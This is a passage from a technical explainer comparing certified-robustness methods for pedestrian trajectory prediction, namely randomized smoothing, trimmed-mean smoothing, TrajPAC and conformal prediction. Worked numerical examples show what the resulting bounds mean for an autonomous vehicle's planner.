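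For trajectories, the user could enlarge the radius by giving later steps wider intervals or leaving some coordinates out. But P applies to each coordinate separately. If each of a path's 24 coordinates satisfies P = 0.99, the guaranteed probability that the whole path is inside its intervals is only 76 per cent.

Averaging many noisy outputs can make the guarantee stronger or weaker than for a single run, depending on how likely each output is to be unsafe. Rekavandi and colleagues have to assume a limited output range, as in the earlier range formula for the mean. Suppose the accepted interval extends 1 m from the forecast, and no output can be more than 10 m away. If the accepted outputs average out to the forecast, the mean stays inside the interval as long as at most a tenth of the outputs are unsafe. With 100 copies, the unsafe share stays within that limit 99 per cent of the time if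 each output has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, but only 10 per cent of the time if the chance is 15 per cent.

The theorem requires the average of the accepted outputs to be within a chosen margin of the forecast, and this must also hold for perturbed inputs. A user who doesn't know the perturbation cannot check the condition for those inputs.

### Trimming before averaging

The second paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* by Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, avoids both assumptions. Its method, α-smoothing, sorts the n outputs for each coordinate, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest.

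The proof depends only on the number of unsafe outputs. In the worst case, they all lie on the same side of the accepted interval. If there are at most αn, trimming removes them all, so the average of the remaining outputs must lie inside the interval. If there are more, the proof assumes the result is unsafe. The probability of success is therefore at least the binomial probability of drawing αn or fewer unsafe outputs. When each output is safe with probability 0.9 and n is 50, this lower bound is 94 per cent for α = 0.15 and 99 per cent for α = 0.2. Without trimming, all 50 outputs would have to be safe, which has a probability of 0.5 per cent.

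To certify a radius, the program finds the smallest safe share q at which the trimmed mean still succeeds with probability P, and uses q in place of P in the RS-Reg formula. In the example with pᵢ = 0.95 and σ = 0.2 m, a single run had no certificate for P = 0.99, but the trimmed mean of 100 outputs has a radius of about 0.20 m with α = 0.35 and 0.27 m with α = 0.49. Unlike the TrajRS radius, this radius covers the value the program returns, because the average of numbers inside an interval is also inside it.

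The main experiment used DSAC*, which works out a camera's position from a photograph it took. In three outdoor scenes with accepted errors of 1 or 5 m, trimming lowered the certified median error at every perturbation size. The certified median error adds 1.5 m to the error of each image whose radius is too small. However, the researchers estimated each probability from 100 samples at only 75 per cent confidence, so as many as a quarter of the estimates could be too high, making their radii too large.

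### Where to centre the tolerance

Zhang and Frank object that RS-Reg and α-smoothing keep the output near the base model's prediction, although the user deploys the smoothed model. They add that centring the accepted region on the smoothed prediction is possible in practice but invalidates the guarantee.

Doubling the bound answers the first part of the objection, because if the smoothed outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs both lie within s of the base prediction, they lie within 2s of each other. The second part seems fixable, because the theorems hold for any centre that is fixed before the counting starts. A program could compute the smoothed prediction from one batch of noisy copies, estimate p from a second batch, and certify that later outputs stay near this computed centre.

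A car can compute either centre while driving, which is an advantage over using the true path. The certificate then describes the prediction's stability rather than its accuracy, just as the certified boxes do.

Their other criticism is harder to answer. Counting outputs as inside or outside ignores how far away they are, while the variance and gradient certificates use that distance.

### TrajPAC: checking the original predictor

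TrajPAC, the 2023 method by several of the researchers behind TrajRS, leaves the predictor unchanged. It checks whether the error can exceed s when every observed coordinate, including those of neighbours, may change by up to r. For what they call label robustness, Zhang and colleagues measure the error as the distance to the true path. For pure robustness, which doesn't require the true path, they measure the distance to the nearest of the model's own forecasts for the clean input.

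The program draws random inputs from the permitted range, records the error for each, and fits a linear function of the coordinates to these errors. The fit minimizes the largest deviation, λ, between the function and any sampled error. The function's maximum is easy to find because it occurs when each coordinate is at the end of its range that gives the larger error. Suppose the fitted error is 0.40 m on the clean input and the absolute values of the slopes add up to 10. With r = 0.03 m, the perturbation adds at most 0.30 m. If λ is 0.10 m, the upper limit on the error is 0.80 m, which is within a tolerance of 1 m.

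If the limit exceeds s, the program checks the samples and the worst point of the linear function for a real violation. It returns "no" if it finds one and "unknown" otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the same four predictors on 15 pedestrian paths, with r = 0.03 m and tolerances of 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness. On average, the upper limit for label robustness was 0.20 to 0.38 m above the largest sampled error, depending on the predictor. Judging by the slopes, the inputs that matter most tended to be the person's own most recent positions, which fits the earlier example of a predictor that extends the last observed step. Because MID needed about 20 hours for 10,000 samples, they used fewer for it, which weakens its guarantee.

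The methods certify different things, even when all use the same tolerance s:

| Method | What it concerns | What holds for perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TrajRS | Forecasts for noisy copies | At least half are safe, for every perturbation up to R |
| α-smoothing | The trimmed mean | Each coordinate is safe with probability P, for every perturbation up to R |
| TrajPAC | The original predictor | The error is at most s, except on a small share of the permitted inputs |

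All three statements also carry a chance of error from sampling. They differ in the perturbations they permit. TrajPAC's 0.03 m per coordinate can add up to a total length of 0.12 m for one person with eight observed positions and 0.27 m for five people. A TrajRS radius of 0.73 m covers all of these perturbations, but it does not apply to a car that uses the predictor without smoothing, for which only TrajPAC's result is relevant.

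TrajRS gives only a lower limit on the true radius, although Zhang and colleagues call its radius "theoretically exact" and say that TrajPAC can at best give a lower limit. The radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) is the largest that anyone can prove from p alone, but for a particular predictor, safe forecasts may remain the majority well beyond it. Estimating p from samples lowers the certified radius further.

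## What a certified bound tells a planner

A planner is the software that chooses a vehicle's route and speed. For a planner, the exact guarantee is this:

For every path X′ with ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ R, the smoothed forecast f̃(X′) lies inside the boxes computed from X at all 12 predicted steps.

The certified bound assumes exact percentiles, and estimating the boxes from samples adds a small chance of error. X is the path the car observed, and X* is the path the person actually walked. If the observation error is at most R, X* is one of the paths X′ that the bound covers, so the boxes contain f̃(X*), the forecast the smoothed predictor would have made from perfect observations.

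Attack experiments usually start from the true path and disturb it. A car has only the disturbed path, but the theorem still applies because the distance between the two paths is the same in either direction. Suppose the smoothed forecast for the observed path ends at (5.6, 0.3), and the final box runs from 5.0 to 6.3 m in x and from −0.3 to 0.8 m in y. If the observation error is at most R, the theorem guarantees that the smoothed forecast for the true path also ends in this box, for example at (6.0, 0.0). The planner doesn't need the true path or the direction of the error to use this guarantee.

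### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the forecast but not what the person actually does. Suppose a person is walking along the pavement at 1.25 m/s, parallel to the road. The smoothed forecast ends at (6.0, 0.0), and the final box measures only 0.4 m by 0.4 m. Right after the last observation, the person turns about 21 degrees towards the road and ends up at (5.6, 2.2), two metres from the nearest point of the box and possibly in front of the car.

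The certificate is still correct. The observed path was straight, and no change of 10 centimetres to it would have made the predictor forecast the turn. A perfect sensor would not have helped either, because the person turned after the last observation.

The boxes also give no guarantee to a developer who certifies the smoothed predictor but deploys the base predictor without smoothing to save time. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, the bounds are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the base predictor's forecasts for the noisy copies, so 62 per cent of those forecasts lie outside the bounds in any one coordinate. The base predictor's forecast for the observed path may lie outside them too.

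If the observation error is larger than R, the theorem no longer applies, and the forecast from the true path may fall outside the box. A planner can prepare for larger errors by computing bounds for several radii from the same sorted forecasts. If σ = 0.2 m and the forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the bounds lie 0.25 m from the median for R = 0.1 m and 0.75 m for R = 0.3 m. The larger radius needs more samples.

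### Treating the boxes as occupied space

The simplest way to plan with the boxes is to keep the car out of them. For each candidate route, the planner computes the area the car would cover at each predicted step. It enlarges the box for that step by the radius of a person's body and rejects the route if the two overlap.

EqMotion's average FBD of 0.99 m corresponds to a square box that extends 0.70 m from the forecast on each side. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, and the predictor expects a pedestrian to walk alongside, half a metre outside the lane. The centre of the pedestrian's body is then 1.35 m from the side of the car. Allowing 0.3 m for the body leaves a gap of 1.05 m, which the box reduces to 0.35 m. A planner that requires 1 m of clearance would drive past normally if it used only the forecast, but would have to slow down or move over by 0.65 m if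 it used the box. If the FBD were 1.7 m, the rough estimate for 95 per cent joint confidence with 100 copies, the box plus the allowance for the body would overlap the car.

Crowds make this harder because the boxes take up space on both sides of the robot. A robot passing between two people who are 3 m apart has 2.4 m of free space without the boxes and 1.0 m with them. For EqMotion, Bahari and colleagues found a neighbour inside the certified boxes in 57 per cent of cases, so pedestrians often walk through space that such a planner would treat as blocked.

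These figures are for the last box, 4.8 seconds ahead. The first boxes are much smaller, and the car computes new ones after every observation, so it can often relax a cautious plan as it gets closer. A car that avoids the boxes can still hit the person, so the planner also needs a margin for ordinary forecasting error. The smoothed EqMotion misses by 1.13 m on average even with clean input. Bahari and colleagues did not test a planner that uses the boxes.

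One could also smooth the planner itself, but averaging a route left of an obstacle with one to its right gives a route into the obstacle. Figueiredo and colleagues smoothed a drone controller that can choose between several routes to a target. They smoothed each group of similar routes separately, which cut the collision rate by 90 per cent compared with an earlier smoothing method.

### How R compares with detection errors and attacks

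R = 0.1 m is small compared with measured perception errors. A common measure, from the *nuScenes* (2019) dataset of recorded drives, is the distance on the ground between the centres of a detected object and its annotated box. It leaves out people the detector missed. *nuCarla* (2025) reports that the camera-based detector BEVFormer has an average error on nuScenes of 0.64 m for pedestrians and 0.46 m for cars. *SIREN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of traffic around emergency vehicles, reports 0.55 to 0.57 m for vehicles.

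Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, tends to be more accurate. *Center Based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2021) presented CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector and tracker. An unofficial archive of benchmark results lists its error as 0.25 m, averaged over object types.

These are errors in a single position. R limits the total error, which is three times as large if all nine observed positions are off by this much.

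| Detector | Error per position | Total over nine positions | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, all object types | 0.25 m | 0.75 m | 7.5 |
| BEVFormer, cars | 0.46 m | 1.4 m | 14 |
| BEVFormer, pedestrians | 0.64 m | 1.9 m | 19 |

A tracker that combines detections over time may reduce these errors, but they can exceed R even in much better data. Da Silva Martins and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 0.1 m for the annotated paths, which gives a typical error of about 0.42 m over nine positions. *Mind the Noise* (2026) models the noise of a car's own sensors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent of the distance to the object, or 0.05 m at 50 m. Even under this mild assumption, the typical error over nine positions exceeds 0.1 m for anyone more than 24 m away.

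A larger R would cover more of these errors, but σ must also increase. With 100 copies and 95 per cent joint confidence, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.5σ. Covering a total error of 0.75 m requires noise of at least 0.5 m per coordinate, and covering 1.9 m requires about 1.3 m. Noise of 1.3 m changes a pedestrian's apparent speed along each axis by 4.6 m/s, more than three times normal walking speed.

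Part of a tracking error may be harmless, though. Since tracking errors tend to persist, a tracker may place the whole path 0.25 m too far to the left. A predictor that uses only positions relative to the last one then returns the same forecast, shifted by the same amount. If the remaining error is at most 0.03 m per position, it adds up to at most 0.09 m, which is within R. The planner could keep the certified box and widen it by 0.25 m to allow for the shift. A developer would need separate limits for the shift and the remaining error, which an average position error doesn't provide.

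Recent attacks also allow changes larger than R, with limits of 0.25 to 1 m for Schumann and colleagues and 0.45 m for DTP-Attack. Moving a single position by 0.25 m produces an error of 2.5 times R. The TrajRS radius of 0.73 m, which Zhang and colleagues report for one scene, is closer to these limits. If only one person's path changes, it allows an error of 0.26 m in each of the eight observed positions, but that certificate covers a majority of the noisy forecasts, not the path the program returns.

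How much these errors harm a forecast depends on their source. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks supply curated paths, and accuracy can fall significantly in deployment. Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) measured the drop for five recent predictors in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*. Noise from the car's own sensors reduced accuracy only a little, but noise in positions that other vehicles sent by radio reduced it much more, because errors in the sender's own location carry over to every object it reports. At high noise levels, forecast errors were up to six times as large.

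### Forecasts from tracker output

Bahari and colleagues got their example of a misleading tracker path by running CenterPoint on nuScenes. They argue that the smoothed predictor is reliable in such cases because its forecasts from the tracker's path and from the annotated path both lay inside the certified boxes.

The paper doesn't report how far the tracker's path was from the annotated path, so we can't tell whether the error was within R. If it was, the theorem guarantees that the forecast stays in the box. If the error was larger than R, as CenterPoint's average error suggests, the forecast stayed in the box without a guarantee. That would be an encouraging sign that the boxes are conservative, but a few scenes can't show how often this happens. It is also unclear from the description whether the boxes were computed from the tracker's path, as they would have to be in a car, or from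 the annotated path.

A better test would run the tracker on every pedestrian in the dataset and record the length of each error. It would then count how often the box computed from the tracker's path contains the forecast from the annotated path. The cases with errors above R would show how quickly that rate falls as the error grows.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a region for the person's true position instead of the forecast. It needs a calibration set, a collection of recorded cases that the predictor did not train on. For the final position, the procedure is:

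1. Run the predictor on n calibration paths and record the final error for each.
2. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
3. Draw a circle with this radius around each new forecast.

The circle contains the true final position with probability at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90 per cent. This holds for any predictor, but an inaccurate one needs a large circle. The probability is an average over cases, so the circles may cover almost everyone who walks straight on and miss most people who turn.

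Bahari and colleagues point out that conformal prediction, unlike smoothing, depends on the noise in the calibration data. Da Silva Martins and colleagues showed how far coverage can fall when the noise changes, using three predictors that output regions meant to contain the true position 95 per cent of the time. When the predictors were trained on clean paths and then given tracker output from a town-centre video, the regions covered the true position in only 26, 75 and 83 per cent of cases. The models estimated these regions themselves, without conformal calibration, but a conformal circle calibrated on clean paths could fail in the same way. Training the worst of the three to handle tracking errors raised its coverage from 26 to 86 per cent, but the average region grew from 0.84 to 8.03 m².

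### The two guarantees on one example

Suppose the smoothed forecast from a pedestrian's true past path ends at (6.0, 0.0), and the pedestrian ends up at (6.0, 1.5). Calibration on clean paths has given a radius of 1.9 m for 90 per cent coverage, about right for normally distributed errors with EqMotion's average of 1.13 m. With clean input, a circle of that radius around the forecast endpoint contains the pedestrian.

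An error of 0.1 m in the observed path moves the smoothed forecast to (6.0, −0.6). The certified box extends 0.7 m to each side of the new forecast, so it still contains (6.0, 0.0), as guaranteed. But the pedestrian is now 2.1 m from the forecast, outside both the box and the circle. An attacker who knew where the pedestrian was going and could always push the forecast 0.7 m in the opposite direction would reduce the circle's coverage from 90 to about 61 per cent.

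| | Certified box | Conformal circle |
|---|---|---|
| Contains | The smoothed forecast from the true past path | The person's true final position |
| How often | Always, apart from sampling error | In at least 90% of cases on average |
| Observation errors | Any kind, up to length R | The same kind as in the calibration data |
| Pedestrians' behaviour | Any | The same as in the calibration data |

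### Combining the two guarantees

A planner can combine the two regions to cover the person's true position despite an input error of up to R. With 90 per cent probability, the person ends up within 1.9 m of f̃(X*), the forecast from the true path. The box computed from the observed path contains f̃(X*), so with the same probability the person is within 1.9 m of some point in the box. In the example, the box reaches y = 0.1 m, so the combined region reaches y = 2.0 m and contains the pedestrian at 1.5 m, but it covers about 24 m², compared with 11 m² for the circle alone.

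Adversarially robust conformal prediction raises the acceptance threshold to allow for input errors. Gendler, Weng and colleagues introduced a version for classifiers, based on randomized smoothing, in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). A score between 0 and 1 measures how poorly a candidate answer fits the input, and the method averages this score over noisy copies of the input. By the Lipschitz lemma, a perturbation of length R or less changes Φ⁻¹ of the average by at most R/σ. The method calibrates a threshold for this transformed average on clean data, adds R/σ to it, and accepts every candidate whose value is below the new threshold.

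For trajectories, the score could be the distance between a candidate final position and the forecast, divided by 5 m and capped at 1. Suppose calibration gives an average distance of 1.9 m, or a score of 0.38. Φ⁻¹(0.38) is −0.31, and adding R/σ = 0.5 gives 0.19. Applying Φ gives a score of 0.58, or 2.9 m. If the distance is capped at 10 m instead of 5 m, the same calculation gives 3.5 m, so this result, like the bound on the mean, depends on an arbitrary range.

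Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues extended the idea to regression in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024). They bound the effect of a perturbation by analysing the network itself, so they don't need smoothing.

Any combined guarantee requires that the observation error is at most R and that pedestrians behave like those in the calibration data. For everyday tracking errors, a developer may do better to calibrate ordinary conformal prediction on output from the tracker that the car will use. The circle then accounts for those errors at their actual size, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can cause errors unlike any in the calibration set.

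### The case for certified bounds

An accuracy score such as FDE is an average over clean recordings, so it doesn't show whether shifting one observed position by a few centimetres would change a forecast substantially. The roundabout attacks showed how poorly an accuracy score can reflect this sensitivity. Certified bounds limit how much the forecast can change under any perturbation up to R, including those no tester has tried, and they work for any predictor without retraining.

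Bahari and colleagues note that the bounds also differ from scene to scene. A planner could slow down whenever the current box is unusually large, even if it never treats the boxes as occupied space. R wouldn't have to match the tracker's errors for this purpose, because a forecast that changes a lot in response to an error of 0.1 m probably also changes a lot in response to larger errors. Some of these warnings would be false alarms, since the bounds are conservative. The planner would also have received no warning about the pedestrian who turned towards the road.

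Retraining on noisy data is the main alternative, and it works well for errors of realistic size. Salehi and colleagues found that it limited the increase in forecast error to a factor of 1.2 for noise levels included in training and 1.5 for higher ones. Cleaning the input with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, still left errors up to four times as large. But these factors are averages for the kinds of noise they tested, and a developer has to anticipate the noise and retrain every model. Smoothing requires neither step, and a developer can also apply it to a retrained predictor.
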